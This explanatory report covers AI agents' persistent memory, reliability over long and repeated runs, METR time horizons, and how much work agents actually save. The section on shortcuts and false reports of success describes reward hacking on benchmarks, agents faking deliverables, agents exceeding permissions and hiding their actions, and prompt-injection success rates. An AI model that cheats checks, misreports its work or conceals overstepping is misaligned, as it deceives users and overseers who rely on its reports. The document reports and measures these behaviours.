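The gate has to protect old information through a long series of updates. If it kept 90% of a number's old value at each update, only 0.2% of the first session's contribution would remain after 60 more sessions (0.9^60). At 99%, about 55% would remain. Zhao and colleagues found that the gate had learned to keep more from sessions that introduced a new subject. After 60 updates, these sessions retained 6.6 times as much of their contribution as sessions that only added detail. Answer accuracy was 86.7% immediately after the relevant session and 86.5% after later sessions.

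On PERMA, which tests whether a model keeps track of a user's preferences over many sessions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 85.5% with RPMem and 72.5% with the full history as text. RPMem saved a session in 0.043 seconds, compared with 12.6 seconds for the searchable store Mem0, and added nothing to the length of the input. But the changed weights also made the model slightly worse at other tasks. The model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.7% to 77.9%, and it lost between one and two points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

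### How much memory helps

A high score on a task doesn't show that memory contributed anything, since the agent might have done as well without it. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, published in August, therefore ran the same agents with persistent memory on and off. Their 204 test sessions belong to 26 series. In most series, an early session teaches the agent a fact, a procedure or a correction. The software then clears the context window, and a later session presents a task that requires the earlier information without repeating it. Scores run from 0 to 1. These are the gains for four of the seven models, all in an agent framework called Hermes:

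| Model | Applying a fact | Repeating a procedure | Thinking to check memory | Using a corrected value | Overall score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 | 0.51 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 | 0.50 → 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 | 0.49 → 0.67 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | 0.53 → 0.66 |

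All seven models gained between 0.13 and 0.24 overall. They gained most on facts and much less on procedures. Gains were also small on tasks where the answer was already stored and the agent only had to decide to look it up. Xue and colleagues designed the tasks to depend on earlier sessions, so the gain on an ordinary week's work would probably be smaller.

With a poor scaffold, memory can lower scores instead of raising them. In the Agent-Zero framework, it lowered MiniMax's overall score by 0.08 and its score on facts by 0.27. Even in Hermes, the agents often planned a task before consulting their notes, or kept an old value beside its correction. Xue and colleagues built a version with five repairs, including making the agent read its memory before it acts and overwriting old values at the end of a session. With MiniMax, the gain from memory on corrected values doubled to 0.24. But the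 score for procedures with memory on fell from 0.55 to 0.38, and the overall score stayed at 0.66.

Xue and colleagues' results also show that a gain can be as misleading as a score. When they added only the rule that forces the agent to check its memory, the overall gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but the agent got worse. Its score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and the gain grew only because its score without memory fell even further.

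In programming, the benefit depends on finding the right memory. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, first published in February, recorded an agent's attempts at 1,100 programming problems and then gave agents 376 related ones. On a subset of 99 related problems, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different kinds of access to the earlier work:

| What the agent received | Problems solved | Gain |
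|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier work | 26.3% | – |
| A summary of the right earlier attempt | 34.3% | +8.1 points |
| The full record of the right earlier attempt | 27.3% | +1.0 |
| All the full records, to choose from | 26.3% | 0 |
| All the summaries, to choose from | 22.2% | −4.0 |

Summaries averaged 217 tokens and full records about 25,600. The summaries helped more, but only when the researchers chose which one the agent received. When the agent chose, it found the right summary for 36% of the problems and did worse than with no memory. Supermemory, a commercial store, found a matching record for 60% of the problems and raised the share solved to 30.3%. These differences are small, since eight points on a set of 99 problems is only eight problems. On the full set of 376 problems, the right summary raised the share solved by between 1.1 and 5.3 points for the five agents tested.

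Even these gains may be larger than an agent would get from most past work. For at least 113 of the 376 problems, the developers had fixed the related problem and the original one with the same code change, so an agent with the right summary had notes on nearly the same repair.

The 161 tasks in *MOMENTO*, by Merin, Anugraha and colleagues (June 2026), are closer to customer service. A simulated user returns over several sessions to make bookings or place orders, and the agent can search summaries of the earlier sessions. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48% in all three. Merin and colleagues report no comparison with memory switched off, so the scores don't show whether memory helped.

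Their more useful finding is that most errors were missing tool calls, and that agents most often left out checks on the user's current situation. An agent that had seen a customer's membership benefits in an old session might not look them up again. A task counts as failed if the agent skips a required check, even when the final booking is right, so the scores partly measure how cautious the agents are.

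The best evidence from developers' ordinary work comes from GitHub, which gave some Copilot users an agent with memory and others one without. Developers accepted 90% of the code changes from the agent with memory and 83% of those from the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, GitHub sells Copilot and so has an interest in the result, and an accepted change may still cause problems later.

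### A naming rule that changes in May

Suppose a coding agent works on an accounting program. In March, a maintainer tells it that the name of any function that reads the database must start with `get_`, and the agent saves this rule. In May, the team changes the prefix to `fetch_`. In June, a user asks for a function that reads a supplier's country. The agent should name this function `fetch_supplier_country`.

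With Copilot's method, the March memory cites two existing functions. If the team renamed all its functions in May, the agent opens the cited lines, finds `fetch_` and saves a correction. But teams often apply a new rule only to new code. In that case the two old functions still start with `get_`, so the check succeeds. The agent uses the wrong prefix and saves the memory again, which restarts the 28-day clock. The cited code is evidence only that somebody once followed the rule, not that the rule is still in force. The team's style guide would have been a better source to cite.

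In Claude Code, the maintainer may add the new rule to CLAUDE.md without knowing that the agent's notes contain the old one. Both rules then go into the input, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. A searchable store that keeps both statements has a similar problem. They are about equally relevant to the request, so the software needs dates or another sign that one replaced the other. A knowledge graph can mark the old link as ended in May, provided the model recognises that the two rules concern the same thing. With RPMem, the May session would weaken the effect of the March one, but the maintainer couldn't open a file to see whether `get_` had gone.

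A good note would read: "Since 12 May, new functions in this project that read the database start with `fetch_`. Older ones keep `get_`. Source: style guide." It gives the date, scope and source, so a later agent can tell where the rule applies and how to check it. The repaired version of Hermes stores memories in roughly this form. Each memory includes the current value, the value it replaced, the scope and an expiry date, but Hermes shows the model only the current value.

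Automatic deletion is a cruder solution. If the March rule had gone unused for 28 days, Copilot would have deleted it before it could do harm. But the same timer would delete a rule for the year-end accounts, which the agent needs only once a year.

### When a memory makes the answer worse

An accurate memory can also do harm if the assistant uses it for the wrong request. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a stored memory that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the memory lets the assistant skip the basics. But the assistant shouldn't treat it as a reason to recommend bitcoin when the user asks what to invest in, or use it in advice about a résumé.

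Liu and Ding's October paper measures four such failures, with 300 questions for each. They first put every retrieved memory into the input word for word, then tried three filters. The relevance filter keeps memories that fit the question. In the other two, a language model also judges what kind of statement each memory is and what the question is about, and fixed rules then decide what to let through. One of these filters judges each memory as a whole. The other first splits it into parts, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a factual claim. The table shows how often answers failed:

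| Failure | No filter | Relevance filter | Whole memories | Split memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| The model applies a preference where it doesn't belong | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| A stored belief overrides evidence in the input | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| The model ignores a preference it should use | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

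The relevance filter didn't help with factual questions, presumably because the harmful memories were on the right subject. Splitting the memories raised the share of correct factual answers from 56.2% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.3% the model achieved with no memories. Kyunghyang Shinmun mentions another study, from Renmin University of China and Lenovo, in which adding a user's personal information lowered factual accuracy by 10.5 points on average.

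All three filters also removed useful preferences, which worsened the results in the last row. Before the experiment, Liu and Ding set a target of cutting failures by ten points overall without lowering accuracy on any task by more than three. The filter that splits memories cut failures by 8.8 points and lowered accuracy on the personal questions by six. Changing how the memories were labelled in the input had no reliable effect.

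No filter solved the problem of beliefs that override evidence. Switching memory off prevented this entirely, but the model then answered only 1% of the personal questions correctly. The scaffold could leave a belief out of the input whenever better evidence is available, but it would first have to recognise the conflict. The figures may be unusually bad, because Liu and Ding tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its reasoning turned off.

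GitHub had much better results when it planted false memories in projects. Its agents noticed the contradictions in every test case and corrected the memories. They had instructions to check each memory against specific lines of code before using it, which may explain much of the difference. The models and tasks also differed, and a claim about code is easier to check than a belief about the world.

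### Notes or learning in the weights

Researchers disagree about whether notes and databases are enough, or whether an agent has to change its weights to learn from experience.

The best argument for notes is that people can control them. A maintainer who finds an old naming rule in a file can delete that line and leave the rest alone. The same file also works with a new model, which is useful because developers release one every few months. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains why memory stored in a model's weights is harder to control. Once an experience is spread across many weights, it is difficult to limit where it applies, trace where it came from or delete it, and an update can damage unrelated abilities.

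Supporters of learning in the weights can reply that a note helps only if the agent looks for it. The small gains in *PAST-Bench* on tasks that required the agent to check its memory suggest that agents often don't look. Changed weights affect every answer without the agent having to search. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. An experienced bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is wrong before they can say why, and a newcomer would not gain that ability from a list of past invoices.

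RPMem's 13-point lead over a model given the full text of the history supports this side less than it seems to, because the comparison favours RPMem. Zhao and colleagues trained its gate on the same kind of question, using other users' histories, while the model with the full text had no such training. A gate trained on PERMA scored 38.1% on another test, compared with 45.7% for a gate trained for that test. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the full text. On a third test, a text-based memory called LightMem beat RPMem by 81.3% to 69.8% when only ten turns of conversation separated the preference from the question. After 300 turns, RPMem was slightly ahead, at 74.8% to 73.5%.

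RPMem weakens two of the objections to storing memory in weights. A new model needs only a new decoder, so the accumulated memory can outlast the old model. When Zhao and colleagues switched from a 4-billion-parameter model to Qwen3-8B in the middle of a user's history, the system still scored 85.4% on one part of PERMA, though a switch in the other direction gave 76.0%. Deletion should also be possible, by rebuilding the memory without the unwanted session. At 0.043 seconds per session, rebuilding a history of 64 sessions would take about three seconds, but the original transcripts would have to be kept, so the system would still need an external store.

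Some systems combine text memory with memory stored in model weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (June 2026) describes an agent that keeps text notes and also updates a small set of weights while it works. *Route to Remember* (2026) observes that no single memory system is best at all three of behaving consistently, recalling facts and recognising when it has no relevant memory, so its software chooses between text and weights for each question.

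Current evidence favours notes for facts and corrections. Notes produced the large gains in *PAST-Bench* and the rise in accepted code at GitHub without any change to the model. They have done less for procedures, where the gains in *PAST-Bench* ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. But Zhao and colleagues tested RPMem on questions about users, so their results don't show that changing the weights would teach an agent to close the accounts better than notes do.

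## Reliability over many steps and repeated runs

An agent that closes a firm's accounts correctly in March can get them wrong in April with the same weights and notes, partly by chance. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same job soon take different paths. Web pages also load at different speeds, and an advertisement may cover a button in one run but not in the next. If each task is run only once, a lucky success raises the score as much as one the agent could repeat every time. Someone who wants to hand over the monthly accounts permanently needs to know whether the agent can repeat its success.

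### Many small risks

Suppose a job takes 318 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any wrong step ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.99^318, or about 4%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a shorter example, in which an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time.

Repairing errors makes an agent much more likely to succeed. If the agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but notices and fixes nine in ten of these errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of success over 318 steps rises to 0.999^318, or about 73%. Without repairs, an agent would need an error rate one-tenth as high to do as well.

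The 4% figure depends on two assumptions: that every error is fatal, and that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

Most errors at a computer aren't fatal. Many steps only look something up, a mistyped command produces an error message, and version control can undo a bad edit. But errors are fatal in steps such as sending a payment. Nobody has measured how many of their errors agents repair in office work, so a repair rate of nine in ten is only an illustration. It is probably too high for the agents in OSWorld 2.0, which did little to correct themselves.

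Errors aren't independent either. Suppose half of all jobs are familiar, with 99.9% success per step, and half are unfamiliar, with 98.1%. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes 73% of the familiar jobs and 0.2% of the unfamiliar ones. That is about 36% overall, nine times as many as the simple calculation predicts. However, clustered errors are also harder to repair. An agent that misreads a date is likely to misread it again when it checks its work, and an agent that has forgotten an instruction can't notice that it is violating that instruction.

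The compounding argument explains why long jobs are risky, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will finish one. That requires testing agents on tasks of different lengths. OSWorld 2.0 found that success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer, and METR has studied this with more tasks and more models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed with a stated probability. It does not measure how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

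1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality testing.
2. The agent attempts each task, usually six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
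4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time, *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*β* has to equal 1/4, so

*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, but only about a tenth when the slope is 0.6. A shallow slope means the agent solves some very long tasks but also fails some short ones.

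Metavert took the following horizons from METR's data file in October 2026. The last two columns follow from them.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min | 10.3 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min | 4.3 | 0.96 |
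| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h | 5.6 | 0.80 |

The choice of success probability can change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The confidence intervals overlap, so either ranking could be wrong, but the 50% figure alone is not enough for a customer who needs dependable results.

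The ratios also test the compounding argument. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its success rate on a task of length *t* would be 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀), and its 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. All six ratios are larger. These agents fail more short tasks and solve more long ones than a constant risk would predict, so something other than length must make some tasks hard for them.

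METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curves gives rough estimates of three and a half minutes for Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the table, and about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long. Locating a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the best models had few failures left. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

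The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

The growth of the horizons is easier to establish than their exact length. METR first found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Metavert, METR now estimates a doubling time of about 129 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. If this pace continued and the slopes stayed the same, it would take about ten and a half months for new models to have an 80% chance of completing tasks that Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of completing, and almost three years for them to have a 99% chance.

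But the measured pace of progress depends partly on the tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Nearly all the changes to the models' estimates are within the original confidence intervals, but together they shortened the doubling time by about 20%.

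How hard it is to multiply the length of task AI can complete also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and results from 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This also makes the three-and-a-half-minute figure for Mythos Preview doubtful, because a model that is 99% reliable on tasks of that length might be almost as reliable on tasks of 20 or 30 minutes.

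The most serious objection is that most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all are self-contained, with results that software can score. The people METR timed had no more background than a new employee would have. A bookkeeper who has worked with a firm for ten years may finish in twenty minutes a task that takes a newcomer two hours, and knows things that aren't in the instructions. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

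OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a success rate of 50% for tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes.

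Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting the data for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google. Naam compares these with the 80% horizons of several hours that others have projected for current models from METR's results and a general index of AI ability. The projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An expert can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which explains some of the gap but not a factor of 33. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. The comparison is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because METR had not measured the models in those projections.

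Task length also explains only part of the variation in success at OpenAI. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A customer therefore can't predict very well from a job's length alone whether an agent will succeed.

METR has begun to address the limits of its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none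 of the tests useful.

### Four attempts at the same task

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at half of the tasks every time or at every task half of the time. Two other measures help to separate these cases. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share that it solves in all *k*. If an agent has the same chance *p* of solving any task on any attempt, then

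pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Pass@*k* matters when somebody can recognise a good result. For example, a programmer with reliable tests can run an agent four times and keep a version that passes. Pass^*k* is the better guide when nobody checks the results, as with a payment run that has to be right every week.

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 676 tasks on simulated Mac computers. The tasks involve 25 programs and allow an agent at most 50 steps. One task is to set a weekday alarm with a certain name and sound, then switch it off. The best results came from OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that can use the screen, typed commands and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs.

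| Model in OpenClaw | First try (pass@1) | At least once in four (pass@4) | All four times (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3% | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 82.8% | 38.5% |

Opus solved 58.6% of the tasks in all four attempts, 26.6% in only some of them, and 14.8% in none. On the tasks it solved only sometimes, it succeeded in about 57% of its attempts. If all tasks were equally hard for Opus, with a 73.7% chance of success on each attempt, it would solve 99.5% of them at least once and 29.5% all four times. The actual figures are 85.2% and 58.6%.

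More attempts can help with the tasks that Opus sometimes solves, provided that someone can identify the successful attempts, but they would probably help little with the tasks it never solved. Those require a better model, a better scaffold or a person. An overall success rate of 73.7% doesn't show how many failures came from each group of tasks.

GPT-5.4 could solve nearly as many of the tasks as Opus, but it was much less consistent. It cost about $0.40 per task, compared with $1.35 for Opus, so three attempts with GPT-5.4 cost less than one with Opus. Those extra attempts are good value only when software can check the results.

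The four attempts were probably not exact repeats. Fu and colleagues made their 676 tasks by writing four versions of each of 169 originals, changing the wording and details such as file names. Every pass@4 and pass^4 figure they published corresponds to a whole number of originals, which suggests that each "attempt" was a different version. For Opus, this would mean 99 originals solved in every version, 45 in some and 25 in none. The results would then measure whether an agent can still do a task when the wording and details change, as they do from one invoice to the next in an office, but not how often Opus fails when it gets the same request again.

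METR's repeated runs show a similar pattern. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, it would solve fewer than 2% of them six times in a row.

Some tasks that an agent never solves may have faulty checkers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that uses only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, reports a first-try score of 69.2% on MacAgentBench, but the official checker gave no credit for any of the 12 tasks in the Clock app. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 70.5%. Fu and colleagues found no wrong verdicts when they read the logs of Opus's runs on every task, so the fault may not have affected their results.

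### The effect of prepared skills

OpenClaw comes with a library of skills for jobs such as editing Apple Notes or sorting email. To see how much these contributed, Fu and colleagues compared tasks that a skill clearly covers with tasks that none does. AgentS3 is another scaffold, which can also run code but has no skill library. These are the first-try scores for Opus 4.6:

| Scaffold | Tasks with a skill | Tasks without a skill |
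|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 89.4% | 45.6% |
| AgentS3 | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Screen, mouse and keyboard only | 55.9% | 16.2% |

OpenClaw was ahead of AgentS3 where it had a skill and slightly behind where it didn't. Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its skill library, not its scaffold design. But AgentS3, which had no skills, also did far better on the tasks in the first column, so those tasks must be easier for other reasons. The lack of skills probably accounts for only a small part of OpenClaw's 44-point drop.

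Fu and colleagues found that, without a skill, five of eight models did better with the screen alone than in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 45.6% with the screen and 33.8% in OpenClaw. But two of the five could not produce OpenClaw's tool calls at all and scored zero there. Of the six models that worked in OpenClaw, three did better with the screen and three did better in OpenClaw.

An agent's reliability can therefore drop abruptly when nobody has prepared a skill for the task. An agent that has handled Apple Notes well for months may do much worse when the firm switches to a notes program that has no skill. The user has no obvious reason to start checking its work again, because the agent and the kind of request look the same as before.

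### Shortcuts and false reports of success

All these measures depend on the recorded successes being legitimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on so many tasks. The 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, as it usually does at METR, 71 hours if those runs are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Cheating also affected other models' results. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

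This behaviour is called reward hacking. The agent satisfies the scoring rule, or appears to, without doing the task as intended. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many solutions and software rewards those that pass a check. If a shortcut passes the check, the training reinforces it.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often models cheat in this way. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, over 25 test scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

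CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, produced much higher cheating rates for models from some of the same developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports 11% for Opus 5.5, the lowest in that comparison, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and between 75% and 78% for models from Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Opus 5.5's rate is almost three times as high in CheatBench as in the other test. Both tests rank Anthropic's models among the most honest and Grok among the least, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent will cheat in ordinary work. The test scenarios also include temptations, such as an answer key within reach, that most office jobs lack.

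Some of what counts as cheating in a test would be harmless at work. The US standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test by finding information it was not supposed to have. At work, a programmer who finds a published fix for a bug has usually done the job well. Other shortcuts would deceive a customer. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on both CheatBench and the Remote Labor Index, told IT Brew that an agent in the freelance projects might use an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model it had not built.

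Perhaps more often, an agent reports success because it has not noticed a mistake, as could have happened with the Harrow invoice. OpenAI's researchers find that work their agents present as finished can contain errors that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents that rarely cheat can still fail in this way.

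Deliberate concealment is reported less often but is harder to guard against. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it was allowed to do and acted deceptively, for example by hiding what it had done. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from or how many others went unnoticed.

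An attacker can also trick an honest agent into doing the wrong thing through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports that Gray Swan's attackers, with up to 15 attacks per test, succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google's models are among the best on this measure, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is the worst on cheating.

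### How often a person has to check

For a user, the most important number is the error rate among jobs the agent reports as finished. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs, fails 10 and flags 6 of those failures. It reports the other 94 jobs as finished, and 4 of them (4.3%) contain errors. An agent that failed 20 jobs and flagged them all would finish less work, but its 80 finished jobs would need no checking.

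Suppose that an undetected error takes 100 times as long to deal with as a check. For an invoice, a check might take three minutes, and a wrong payment might lead to five hours of phone calls and corrections. If a check finds every error, and we ignore the time needed for repairs, checking every job saves time when more than 1% of jobs contain a hidden error. At 2%, the errors in 100 unchecked jobs take as much time as 200 checks, twice as long as checking all 100 jobs. At 0.5%, they take only as much time as 50 checks, so checking every job takes longer than dealing with the errors.

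If the jobs all look alike, the user should check every job when the failure rate is above 1% and none when it is below. Few published scores come near this threshold. An agent at its 80% horizon fails one task in five, so it would have to flag about 96% of its failures before the user could safely stop checking. To keep the failure rate on a 318-step job to 1%, an agent could make only about one unrepaired fatal error in 32,000 steps.

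Checks also miss errors. If a check finds only half of them, it prevents half as much damage as a perfect check, so checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 2%. Even if the user checks every job, half the errors still get through. At an error rate of 5%, checking everything costs 350 per 100 jobs, including the missed errors, while not checking costs 500. The user then needs a better check or a better agent. Shortcuts are a particular problem because an agent that has learned to satisfy checks may make errors that a quick look won't reveal.

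Users can do much better if they know where the errors are likely to be. Suppose that 80 of 100 invoices come from familiar suppliers, with a hidden error rate of 0.3%, and 20 are unusual, with a rate of 5%:

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Expected cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the unusual invoices | 20 | 24 | 44 |

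The failures in MacAgentBench cluster in certain kinds of task, so a person can concentrate on supervising those and leave the rest alone. An agent with the same average score but evenly spread errors would need more supervision.

A long job may also need checks along the way, so that the agent doesn't build on a mistake. Suppose an unrepaired error occurs once in 1,000 steps, and a check takes as much work as redoing five steps. Checking every *k* steps then adds 5/*k* steps of work per step of the job. Rework adds about *k*/2,000, because an error occurs on average halfway between two checks. The total is lowest when *k* is 100, or about three checks in a 318-step job. This works only for steps the agent can redo. A mistake does much more harm once a payment is sent, so the agent should also check before sending one, whatever the interval.

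The user first has to estimate *p*. As with a benchmark, it takes roughly 300 correct results in a row to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At 20 jobs a day, that takes three working weeks. The user has to start the count again if the developer replaces the model, the scaffold changes or the firm gives the agent a new kind of work.

Occasional spot checks are a weak safeguard against such changes. Suppose the user now checks only one of the 20 daily jobs, and an update raises the hidden error rate to 5%. The user would need 20 working days, on average, to find the first error. By then the agent would have made about 19 other errors that nobody had seen, which would cost as much as 1,900 checks.

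An agent can save a user work even if the user has to check every job. Suppose checking a job takes a tenth as much work as doing it, and the agent fails half the time. For ten jobs, the user does ten checks and redoes five jobs, which is as much work as doing six jobs. This saves 40% of the work, but the user can't leave the agent unattended.

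## Automation and assistance in actual work

An agent can save its user 40% of the work on a job without automating it. An agent has automated a job when nobody has to specify the job anew, watch the agent, check the result or repair it, or when all this takes much less effort than doing the job. A simple ratio expresses this:

*h* = the time a person spends on the job with the agent ÷ the time the job takes by hand

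A job counts as automated when *h* is close to zero. There is no agreed cutoff, but 0.1 seems reasonable. At higher values, the person delegates with review, handing over the job and checking the result. In step-by-step assistance, the person takes part throughout, so *h* may be close to 1. It exceeds 1 if the agent causes more work than it saves.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists sending meeting reminders among the tasks in which agents act most independently. If nobody reads the reminders before they go out, the agent has automated that job. A programmer is delegating if they ask an agent to fix a bug, leave it to work, and read the change before accepting it. Under Claude Code's default settings, the user must approve each action, so the agent is assisting. The programmer could switch between these arrangements without changing the model, so *h* depends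 on how people use an agent as well as on what it can do.

### Developers with and without AI

For experienced programmers in early 2025, *h* was above 1. METR paid a group of them $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a February update (METR, 2026). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

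METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and Bowley warns against posts that present the update as proof of an 18% gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

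METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true saving is 20%, but the experiment will measure 5% if the developer holds back those two tasks. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Recording time had also become difficult because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

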